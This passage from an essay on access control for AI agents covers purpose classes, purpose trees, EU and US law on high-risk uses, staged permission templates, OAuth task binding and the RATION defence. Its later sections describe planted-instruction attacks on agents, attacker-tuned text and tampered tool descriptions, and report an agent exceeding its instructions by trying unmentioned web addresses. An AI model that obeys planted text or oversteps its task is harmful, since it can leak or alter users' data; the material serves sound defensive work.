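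The drawback is that many apps fit no domain. The list has none for payments or bookkeeping, for instance. Another engineer, in the thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, says that the best option for such an app is to offer Siri up to ten ready-made shortcuts. Apple decides when the list grows. A Japanese developer's summary, *App Intent Domains と Assistant Schemas まとめ*, counted 12 planned domains for iOS 18, released in 2024.

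Apple's domains are based on types of app rather than goals. Siri uses the same schema to draft a reminder to a debtor and an email that leaks the salary file. A deployer can therefore learn from Apple how to keep a list closed, but needs another source for the classes.

### How finely to divide the list

A company could put all its finance work into one class or split it into fifty. Broad classes leave less doubt about where a request belongs, and they last longer. Over 114 days in 2025, information inquiry fell from 38 to 33 percent of Copilot prompts while content refinement rose from under 22 to 28.5 percent, and Counts and colleagues could describe the shift without changing any classes.

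But a broad class has to permit everything that any request in it needs. Zhu and Wang discuss the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". If one class covers the whole request, the agent is allowed to delete records before the user has approved anything. Zhu and Wang therefore split the task into two grants of authority. The first covers only reading and summarising. The system issues the second, for deletion, after the user has picked a particular record and confirmed the choice.

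Narrow classes avoid this problem but create others, starting with upkeep. Internet Explorer's five zones and 88 actions gave an administrator 440 settings. With 332 classes, the same 88 actions would need 29,216. Templates and inheritance would fill in most of those, but somebody would still have to check the results.

Narrow classes also overlap. A list of *n* classes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that somebody might confuse, or 45 pairs for 10 classes and 54,946 for 332. Most of these pairs are nothing alike, but some are similar enough that a request can fit both classes. Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 O\*NET activities per conversation in what the user wanted, and 3.26 in what Copilot did, across the 105,000 Copilot conversations. Some conversations contained several requests, so these figures exaggerate the overlap for a single request, but a deployer with 332 classes should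 still expect many requests to fit more than one.

Using a moderate number of classes seems to reduce agreement between labellers only slightly. In the study of people seeking advice from chatbots, two labellers agreed almost as well with 25 topics as with seven. The reason to stop at a few dozen classes is more the work of maintaining the permissions than a sudden drop in people's ability to sort requests.

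The permissions also provide a sensible rule for dividing requests into classes. If two classes would receive the same permissions, the deployer can merge them, unless the law treats the two purposes differently. If some requests in a class need a power that the others should not have, the deployer should split the class. For example, reminding a debtor and passing the debt to a collection agency serve the same goal, but only the second gives customer data to another company. Under this rule, the deployer adds a class only when it has a new distinction to enforce.

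### Tests for a usable class

Before attaching permissions to a candidate class, the deployer can put it through some simple checks.

| Test | How to apply it | A class that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rule anything out? | Name a tool or record that the agent has but this class does not need | "Finance", which needs nearly everything |
| Do people agree on it? | Have two people sort the same requests and calculate kappa | "Analysis", which one person uses for any question with numbers in it |
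| Does it have clear neighbours? | For each similar class, write down a request that belongs there instead | "Invoices" next to "debt collection", since a reminder about an unpaid bill fits both |
| Does it end? | Describe the finished job, so that the permissions can lapse | "Supporting the finance chief" |
| Does anyone need it? | Count its requests in a fresh sample, and keep an empty class only if somebody can say when the job will next arise | A class copied from a job description |

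The last check needs requests that nobody used to build the list, because a list will fit the examples it came from. Suppose the company sets aside 200 logged requests, and 150 of them fit one class, 34 fit two and 16 fit none. (These numbers are invented, though 16 in 200 matches the 8 percent that Copilot's classes left unclassified.) Of the 34 requests that fit two classes, 30 fit both "invoices" and "debt collection". The company drops "invoices", which is a subject rather than a goal, and moves its requests to debt collection, supplier payments or the monthly accounts. If each of those 30 now fits only one class, four requests in the sample still fit two.

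The 16 leftovers are also worth reading. If ten of them concern the same job, the list is missing a class. If they have nothing in common, adding a class for each would only make the list worse.

### Arranging the classes in a tree

A deployer does not have to settle on a single level of detail. The purpose tree, which Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) also use in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, lets the company set a rule for a whole branch at once and make exceptions further down. A small tree for finance might look like this:

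- Finance
  - Reporting
    - Board reporting
    - Monthly accounts
  - Debt collection
  - Payments
    - Supplier payments
    - Payroll

Suppose the company lets its agent use the supplier ledger for finance but not for payments. The set of allowed purposes is A = {Finance}, the set of prohibited purposes is P = {Payments}, and the permitted purposes are again A↓ − P↕.

- A↓ contains all eight purposes in the tree, since everything lies below Finance.
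- P↕ contains Payments, its descendants Supplier payments and Payroll, and its ancestor Finance.
- Subtracting the second set from the first leaves Reporting, Board reporting, Monthly accounts and Debt collection.

Finance itself is excluded, even though it is the only purpose the company expressly allowed, because the general label would include the forbidden part, as with "marketing" in the earlier example. If the system can tell only that a request concerns finance, the agent cannot open the ledger until somebody establishes which kind of finance. A deployer who left the ancestors out of P↕ would lose this protection and give the widest permissions to requests with the vaguest label.

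The effect of a prohibition depends on its position in the tree. If the company prohibits only Payroll, then P↕ is {Payroll, Payments, Finance}, and the agent may use the ledger for Supplier payments as well as for the four purposes above. If it prohibits Finance, no purpose in the tree is allowed, whatever A contains. Byun and colleagues give a similar example, in which a prohibition at the root blocks every purpose.

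The position of each class also affects what a prohibition covers. Payroll could reasonably sit under a Personnel branch instead of under Payments. If it did, and the company allowed both Finance and Personnel, a ban on Payments would no longer stop the agent from using the data to pay salaries. Byun and Li acknowledge that a structure in which a purpose can have several parents might be preferable here, but chose a tree because a database can store and check it efficiently. A company with a few dozen classes could probably manage the extra parents. If it keeps a tree, it has to check each prohibition against every branch that might contain a related purpose.

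New classes carry a similar risk, because anything added below an allowed purpose is automatically allowed. If somebody adds "Refunds" directly under Finance, the agent is allowed to use the ledger for refunds even though nobody has decided that it should. If they had added it under Payments instead, the existing ban would have covered it.

For the same reason, a company should not adopt a hierarchy produced by clustering as is. Clio groups requests whose descriptions have similar meanings, so it may well put "summarise this supplier's invoices" and "pay this supplier's invoices" together. That helps an analyst browsing a map, but in a purpose tree it would put a payment under a branch that the company had approved for reading.

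*A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) adds a third set to the acceptable and unacceptable purposes. Data may be used for purposes in this set only under stated conditions. The company could place Debt collection there and let the agent use the ledger to chase customers only once the finance chief has approved the list of debtors.

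## Purposes that the law already defines

Several laws define particular purposes that an agent might serve, and a deployer's classes have to respect those boundaries, though no law supplies a complete list. For example, EU law imposes heavy duties on ranking job applicants that it does not impose on ranking suppliers' bids. Both tasks involve reading a folder of documents and writing a list, so they may use the same tools, but a deployer should keep them in separate classes even if their permissions match.

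### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The broadest rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 lets an organisation collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier explain in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that the organisation has to define the purposes by the time it collects the data. They trace a similar principle back to 1973.

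An organisation that wants to use the data for a new purpose can ask for consent or, in some cases, rely on a specific law. Otherwise the new purpose must be compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging this. Suppose a software company has an agent that answers support tickets from private customers. The company now wants the agent to search old tickets for recurring faults and to give each customer a score that the sales team will use to set prices.

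| Factor in Article 6(4) | Finding recurring faults | Scoring customers |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both aim to fix customers' problems | Weak, since a score solves nobody's problem |
| Context, including the customer's relationship with the company | Customers would expect it | People who ask for help do not expect it to affect their price |
| Nature of the data | Descriptions of faults are rarely sensitive | Tickets may mention illness or debt, which could affect the score |
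| Possible consequences for the customer | Almost none | Higher prices |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms | The company can remove names first | The company has to link each score to a customer |

The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors, but in each case here they all support the same conclusion. Finding faults is very probably compatible with the original purpose of answering tickets, while scoring customers is very probably incompatible with it. A score that moved frustrated customers to the front of the support queue would be harder to judge, because it is more closely related to the original purpose and has milder consequences.

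Customer support and customer scoring therefore need separate classes, and only the support class should have access to the tickets. Webber gives similar advice from a company lawyer's perspective in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*. For a support request, she suggests limiting the agent to contact details and recent transactions related to the request, and ending its access once the purpose is served. She also questions whether a procurement agent needs whole litigation files when a supplier's risk score might be enough. She worries that agents combine data from many systems, so they can easily end up using it for purposes that nobody told the customers about.

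The compatibility test is weaker in practice than it looks. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call purpose limitation "rather toothless", partly because organisations judge the compatibility of their own plans. They add that consent removes the need for the test, that the GDPR presumes research and statistics to be compatible, and that purpose limitation stops applying once an organisation anonymises the data. So the software company could write a favourable assessment of the customer scores and might never have to defend it.

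### The French regulator and general-purpose systems

A rule that requires specific purposes is awkward for developers of general-purpose AI, who don't know how people will use their systems. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, addresses this in *Define the purpose of the processing in the development phase*. If a developer knows how people will use the finished system, that use can also serve as the purpose of development. Otherwise, the developer can state the type of system and its technically feasible functions. CNIL recommends adding the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions that the design excludes and, as far as possible, the conditions of use.

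Under CNIL's concession, a developer might state its purpose as "a large language model that can summarise, translate and write code". This describes what the system can do but not what anyone wants to achieve with it, so it would be useless as a purpose class. The concession is sensible for a developer, who would otherwise have to invent a narrow, implausible purpose. But it covers only the development phase. A company that uses the finished model to process its customers' tickets knows what it wants to achieve and has to specify that purpose.

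### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The GDPR restricts what organisations do with personal data, while the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems. A high-risk purpose places extra duties on a system's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) and its deployers, but does not in itself make the system illegal. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), lists duties of risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

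These duties have not begun. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks. One reason was that guidance on classification, due on 2 February 2026, was late. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this helped speed the postponement through. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and consulted on them until 23 June. Jones Day expected a final version before the duties begin, but that version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

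Under the draft, classification starts from the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Two companies could sell the same model and have it classified differently because their advertising describes different uses. A deployer's taxonomy instead classifies what users ask for, regardless of what the provider intended.

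The next step is to compare the intended purpose with Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private services and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the uses listed under each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. If the software company's score predicts whether private customers will pay their bills, it probably counts as this use. The same score for corporate customers would not, because the European Commission excludes systems that assess only companies.

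### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category if it only

1. performs a narrow procedural task,
2. improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
3. detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
4. prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

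The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label involves a judgement that can affect the decision. A system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is doing preparatory work, but one that recommends an outcome for a particular claimant is not.

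None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. The score for private customers would therefore not qualify. Adding a human reviewer does not make a system eligible either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change a system's purpose, so human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

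The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The authorities can overrule the decision, and they can penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties.

### A recruiter asks for a ranking

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for one post and asks the company's general assistant to pick the best five. Ranking applicants is one of the European Commission's own examples of a high-risk use, even where recruiters can override the result. Other requests that the same recruiter might make on the same day come out differently:

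| Request | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag discriminatory wording in the job advertisement | Outside Annex III | It selects nobody |
| Send each applicant an acknowledgement | Exempt | It has no effect on who gets the job |
| Check applicants' bar membership against the official register | Exempt | The only results are "confirmed" and "not confirmed" |
| Arrange the interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical |
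| Look for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | It concerns decisions that people have already made |
| Pick the best five applicants | High-risk | It shapes the decision |
| Run background checks and give each applicant a risk score | High-risk | It is profiling, so no exception can apply |

To follow the law, the deployer needs at least two classes for these seven requests instead of a single "recruitment" class, one for evaluating applicants and one for the administrative work around them. The two can be hard to tell apart from the request alone. "Sort these applications" is procedural if the recruiter wants them sorted by date, but high-risk if the recruiter wants the best ones first.

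Splitting the ranking among several agents does not avoid the duties. One agent could extract qualifications from the CVs, another could score them and a third could put the scores in order, and each step might look procedural. The European Commission treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, even if some would be exempt on their own. A separate interview scheduler that feeds nothing into the ranking can keep its exemption.

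The provider's duties fall on either the assistant's maker or the recruiter's employer, depending first on how the maker describes its product. If the maker presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses under the draft. The assistant was therefore already high-risk before the recruiter made the request, and the maker has the provider's duties. This remains true even if the terms of service rule out recruitment, if the maker's advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs.

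If all the maker's materials clearly exclude recruitment, Article 25 applies. Under it, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The employer might then be responsible for risk management and technical documentation for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

It is less clear whether a single request modifies a system's intended purpose. A company that builds a "rank applicants" button for its recruiters has surely modified it, but a recruiter who asks the system to rank applicants once, against company policy, may only have misused the tool. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the point. Meanwhile, the deployer's taxonomy could serve as evidence. An employer that lists "ranking applicants" as a permitted purpose can hardly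 argue that it never intended the use.

### The US list of presumed high-impact uses

The US government has a comparable list for its own agencies, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 as part of memorandum M-25-21. It names 15 categories of use presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and hiring federal employees. Some categories, such as hiding protected speech or translating when the answer will be legally binding, have no obvious counterpart in the EU's eight areas. Unless it obtains a waiver, an agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give the people affected a way to appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI for that purpose.

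Unlike Annex III, OMB's list is not exhaustive. The presumption is also rebuttable, because a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to employment. An official who concludes that the output is not a principal basis for such a decision must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

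The recruiter's request shows how much this condition matters. Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, applies it to federal hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Ranking candidates is presumed high-impact, but Kupor considers it typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the hiring criteria and the candidate's own answers, reviews the whole application package, and justifies the decision from that record. If officials merely approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact.

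The same ranking can therefore be high-risk in the EU and not high-impact in the US, because careful human review can change the American classification but not the European one. The American classification depends more on what happens in practice, but its conditions are hard to meet without giving up most of the benefit of the ranking. If reading an application takes ten minutes, the recruiter's 200 applications take about 33 hours. The ranking saves time mainly by letting the recruiter skip the lowest-ranked applications, which means nobody has independently judged those applicants. However, Kupor lets officials review how a score was derived "in summary form", which could allow a much quicker check.

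Agencies have used the principal-basis condition to stop designating systems as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory, of which agencies designated 445, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. It also found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer designated as high-impact in 2025. These included systems that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Only eight uses went from unflagged in 2024 to high-impact in 2025.

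AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB's file, also counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four they designated high-impact. Some of these decisions may well be right, since the presumption is deliberately broad, but the agencies were judging their own systems.

A designation does not guarantee the safeguards either. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. By AI Analytics' count, agencies report an established appeals process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. They give no answer for 317, which may mean that no process exists or only that they left the field blank.

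### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, covers a single purpose, therapy. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public, including therapy offered through AI, and the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as keeping notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, engage in therapeutic communication with clients, produce treatment plans that they have not approved, or detect emotions or mental states.

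These rules are clear enough for a company that advertises an AI therapist, but they are much harder to apply to an ordinary request from an anxious person. Suppose a client writes to a therapy practice's scheduling agent, "Please move Thursday's session, I'm too anxious to leave the house." Moving the session is administrative, but the Act's examples of therapeutic communication include offering reassurance or empathy in response to emotional distress. An agent that suggests a breathing exercise has very likely engaged in therapeutic communication. An agent that says it is sorry to hear this and moves the session probably has not, because the definition also requires an intent to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern.

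An agent that passes the therapist every message containing anything beyond a scheduling request never has to judge how the client feels. This is safer than having the agent pick out distressed messages, because recognising distress looks a lot like detecting emotions or mental states, which is on the list of things a professional may not let AI do.

Suppose an office worker in Chicago makes the same plea to a general assistant, asking for help with anxiety before a presentation. No licensed professional is involved, so the question becomes whether the assistant's provider is offering therapy. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, and a breathing exercise might improve it. But the Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to be therapy. That exemption would cover a web page about breathing exercises,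 but it is unclear whether it covers a reply that a model writes for one person.

Critics raised this uncertainty soon after the Act passed. In the Daily Herald, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned whether a website disclaimer would be enough to comply. The headline of Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* suggests that people will also keep bringing their worries to general chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois as of November 2026.

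A deployer should put explaining what anxiety is and treating somebody's anxiety in separate classes. Neither needs any tools and their permissions would look identical, but the agent is allowed to say different things in each.

### Binding a model to its purpose

The laws above restrict personal data, AI systems and services. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to restrict trained models as well. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric disorders from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered in order to improve treatment, and the hospital anonymised both the data and the model. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurance company, which could run it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. Because the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer assesses an applicant, but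 applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to prevent this. A developer could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who wanted to train a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. Without the second rule, the hospital could sell the anonymised recordings and let the insurer train its own model. In a 2025 talk, also called *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff discussed implementing the proposal through a tiered system for registering models, monitoring them and, where necessary, restricting their purposes.

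One objection is that such rules would hinder research, because the value of large datasets often lies in uses that nobody foresaw. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the rules would help research, because patients are more willing to volunteer their data if they trust that it will not reach an insurer. This is plausible for medical studies, which depend on volunteers, but less so for models whose developers never asked anybody for the data.

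General-purpose models pose a bigger problem. People wrote the text that a language model trains on for many purposes, but not to help prepare a finance chief's board packet. If regulators applied the first rule literally, it would prohibit the models behind most agents. But the rule would exclude almost nothing if they accepted purposes as loose as those CNIL allows, such as "a language model that can summarise and translate". Even the proposal's own example of a purpose, "medical care", leaves much room for disagreement about what it covers.

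A defender of present EU law could also point out that assessing risk for life and health insurance is on the Annex III list, and that an insurer that turned a diagnostic model to that use could acquire a provider's duties under Article 25. But those duties would only require the insurer to manage the model's risks, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to stop the insurer from having the model at all. They argue that a model able to infer psychiatric illness from anyone's voice gives its owner power over people before the owner uses it, and that individuals can rarely detect or prove misuse afterwards. Their case is strongest for models like this one, which have a narrow original purpose and an obvious harmful second use.

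## What each class permits an agent to do

A class affects an agent only once somebody attaches permissions to it. The deployer can do this with a *template*, a set of permissions that a responsible person approves in advance for every request in the class. When a request arrives, the system takes the template for its class, fills in details such as the quarter and the recipients, and enforces the resulting permissions until the task ends.

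### What a template has to contain

A list of tools is not enough to define what a class permits. Many web services let a program act for a user through OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives the program a digital token carrying permissions called scopes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them, how often the agent may use the permission, or when the task is over. A template for board reporting has to specify all four.

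Zhu and Wang tested this in a small simulation that included seven ambiguous or hostile tasks. When they only hid the tools that a request did not need, two of the seven still ended in an unsafe action, because a permitted tool can receive a harmful value. For example, an agent that may create an expense entry for 23.50 can also create one for 2,350. When the system also checked the contents of each call, none of the seven ended in an unsafe action.

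Permissions can also be partial or conditional. Zhu and Wang's gateway can refuse a call, ask the user to clarify, save the action as a draft, preview its effects, wait for confirmation, or execute it. In a board-reporting template, an agent could read a forecast immediately but would need confirmation to publish the packet.

A guide for OpenFGA, an open-source system for storing and checking permissions, describes how to enforce such rules. The agent starts each task with no permissions. The deployer's software then writes a record for each thing the task may do, such as posting to one particular Slack channel, and can add an expiry time or a maximum number of calls. Each check can also confirm that the calling agent is the one assigned to the task. When the task ends, the software deletes the records. If the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent also starts with no permissions,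 and the deployer can either share the task's permissions with it or give it a narrower set. The guide does not settle how to translate a user's intent into the right records, which it describes as an area of active research.

The usual rule for filling in a template is least privilege, which means granting the smallest set of permissions that is enough for the job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a job can have two smallest sets, neither of which contains the other. Suppose an agent needs to read a forecast in the board folder. One permission lets it read every finance file, and another lets it read and edit the files in that folder. Either is enough, but the first also exposes the salary file and the second also lets the agent change the forecast, so somebody has to decide which risk is worse.

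Software companies leave this choice to the deployer. Google publishes the scopes for every function of 517 of its programming interfaces, and where a function lists several, any one is enough and the developer chooses. Microsoft rates permissions by privilege level, but two candidate permissions for the same task can get the same rating. The paper's tasks come from the structure of these published tables rather than from real agents, so they do not show how often deployers face the problem. A template at least lets the deployer make the choice once, with time to think, instead of leaving it to a model at every request.

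### The board packet in three versions

When the finance chief asks an agent for the board packet, nobody knows yet which figures will disagree or which systems hold the final figures. If the company granted permissions for the whole job at the start, the agent could publish the packet before anyone had seen a draft. The company can instead grant the permissions in three versions.

| Version | The agent may | The agent may not | The next version begins when |
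|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Read this quarter's finance reports and forecasts, compare versions, read draft and internal board papers | Change anything, send anything outside the company, approve final figures | The agent has found the material, and any differences between figures are of the expected size |
| 2. Drafting | Do all of the above, and write and assemble a draft packet | Publish, send anything outside the company, approve final figures | The finance chief has had the promised call and agrees to release |
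| 3. Release | Do all of the above, and publish the packet | Approve final figures | – |

No version in the table lets the agent write to the finance records, so an agent asked to "reconcile" two totals can report that they disagree but cannot change either of them.

A service outside the model has to issue each new version, because the stages would only delay an agent that could promote itself. If the reading stage turns up something unexpected, such as a subsidiary whose results have changed since the last forecast, the service does not move on to drafting, and the finance chief decides whether the agent may open that subsidiary's ledger. The company can approve predictable additions in advance, such as last quarter's packet for comparison. Otherwise every missing permission interrupts the work, and the staff who handle the interruptions will be tempted to widen the template until it restricts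 very little.

The reading stage gives some protection against planted instructions, because an agent that reads one in a spreadsheet cannot yet change or send anything. But the planted text may still be in the model's context when the release stage begins, so the finance chief's approval should cover one particular draft rather than publication in general. Zhu and Wang's gateway does something similar for risky actions by computing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the action it previewed and rejecting the action if it has since changed.

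The components that check tool calls must also use the version in force. If the agent's token lists its permissions, a component can check a call without a lookup, but it may keep accepting an old token after the finance chief has withdrawn approval. If the token contains only a reference, the component looks up the current version for every call, and the agent can't act while the lookup service is down. A company that cares most about quick withdrawal should prefer the lookup, at least for publishing.

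### Binding tokens to an approved task

OAuth has no object that represents a whole task, so an agent on a long job collects a series of separate tokens. Each may be valid even after the user has withdrawn approval for the work. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes to fill this gap with a record called a Mission. The proposal is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, a working document of the kind from which internet standards sometimes develop. It works in five steps:

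1. The agent's software submits a structured description of the task, with its goal, the resources it concerns and any constraints, instead of asking for scopes.
2. The authorization server, which issues tokens, derives the concrete permissions that the task needs.
3. A person approves those permissions. The server records the Mission, with one hash of the task description and another of the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later changes.
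4. Every token for the task carries the approved permissions or a subset of them, along with the hash of the full set.
5. Before the server issues or renews a token, it checks that the Mission is still active.

The person approves the task once, and no later token can exceed that approval. Anything broader needs a new approval and a new Mission. For the board packet, the finance chief would have to approve reading first and drafting separately, or approve both at the start and have the server issue read-only tokens first. Release would need its own approval in either case.

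Revoking a Mission stops new tokens from being issued but does not undo the agent's past actions. Tokens the agent already holds may also work until they expire, unless the service that receives them checks the Mission's status. More importantly, the draft does not require anyone to check whether an individual action serves the task. A token that permits reading the forecasts still works when the agent is following a planted instruction. McGuinness considers the scheme sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived, narrow tokens, and says that agents taking consequential actions on their own need separate checks at run time.

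This is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 7 January 2027. It deliberately leaves open how the server derives permissions in the second step, although McGuinness mentions a registry of standard task types as possible future work. In the simplest conforming deployment, the agent's software proposes the permissions and the server only narrows them.

A template could fill this gap and make the approval more meaningful. A finance chief shown forty lines of resource names and operations will probably approve them without much thought. If someone who knows the finance systems has already reviewed the board-reporting template, the finance chief only has to check the parts specific to this request, such as the quarter and the recipients.

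### Templates built from past behaviour

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives most of each template's contents from records of what agents did on similar tasks. Researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two universities developed the system, also called RATION, which combines two sources of rules.

The first source of permissions is the past runs in each task category. A language model groups past requests into a few categories per domain, which for finance are research, trading, payments and mixed operations. In each category, an agent may use only the tools that agents used in that category's past runs. Each category also has limits on the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Each limit is the 95th percentile of past runs. A request that fits no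 category goes to a fallback category with looser rules.

The second source is the user's request. A model extracts explicit limits from it. For example, it would extract one permitted recipient and a maximum of two emails from "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages". The category, report delivery, supplies the tools for reading reports and sending email.

A program with no language model then checks every call. If a call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list, RATION blocks it. If a call would exceed one of the three behavioural limits, RATION holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half. For an agent with a limit of 40 calls, RATION would hold the 41st call, then the 61st and the 91st. This leniency is necessary because, if new tasks resemble old ones, about one ordinary run in twenty will exceed any given limit. But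 a hijacked agent that persists can also get past these limits, so they only slow it down.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap, a benchmark in which agents work in 14 domains, such as medicine and customer service, while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They built the templates from four fifths of the tasks, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth, so that no templates were tested on the tasks that produced them.

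| Defence on DTap | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
| Tool Filter, which restricts the agent's tools | 11.2% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% |

RATION cut successful attacks by more than half with almost no loss of usefulness. Tool Filter stopped more attacks, but only by also keeping the agent from doing most of its work. On three other benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks to 1.4 percent or less.

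Much of the protection came from the user's own words, so the result is weaker evidence about the value of classes than it first appears. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another for DTap's telecom tasks and for AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks.

| Controls switched on | Successful attacks, telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
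| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Limits on totals, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Tool list, from the category | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Behavioural limits, from the category | 6.4% | 1.4% |

In telecom, limits from the request account for 27.6 of the 35.9 percentage points of improvement. This may somewhat overstate their contribution, since the tool list might have stopped some of the same attacks if the researchers had switched it on first. The category's rules still more than halved the attacks that remained after the request's limits were applied.

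Even that gain hardly depended on separate categories. With a single policy for the whole telecom domain, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6.4 percent with a policy for each category. The telecom categories were answering questions from a public forum, reviewing accounts, and notifying customers, which seem different enough to need different tools. On AgentDyn, the figures were 2.1 and 1.4 percent. A deployer whose agent works in one narrow domain might reasonably settle for a single template.

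I would be more cautious about an agent that works across a company. The benchmark supplied the domain, so even the single policy was limited to telecom work. A company's general assistant may have tools for payroll, sales and legal work, and somebody first has to establish which of these a request concerns. The test also measured only planted attacks, not whether separate categories stop an agent from opening the salary file of its own accord or help the company keep to the legal distinctions between purposes.

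Du and colleagues ran one test without an attacker, in which a web address that the user named returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent went beyond its instructions in 83.3 percent of runs, for example by trying addresses that nobody had mentioned. RATION reduced this to zero, and the best of the other defences reduced it to 25 percent. With RATION, the agent still completed every task in which no error occurred.

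They also checked by hand the categories that models had assigned to 100 tasks, and found every assignment consistent with the task. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 100 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. The models also chose from only a handful of broad categories per domain, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately they would classify requests at a company with several dozen overlapping classes.

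Attacks succeeded more often when attackers knew the system and tuned their planted text against RATION, with a success rate of up to 15.7 percent on telecom tasks. Most of the successful attacks tampered with tool descriptions, which RATION's design treated as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced that rate to 1.2 percent. RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent on these tasks.

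A company that wants to build templates this way needs enough clean records. The tool list includes anything an agent used even once, so if an agent strayed into the salary system in a single past run, the template would permanently include that system. The past runs in the experiments contained no attacks, which a real company cannot take for granted. With fewer than 20 past runs, the 95th percentile is the highest value on record, and a company that prepares four board packets a year would need five years to collect 20 runs. For rare tasks, a person should write the template, and someone should review any tool list that comes from logs before it takes effect.

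### Granting too much or too little

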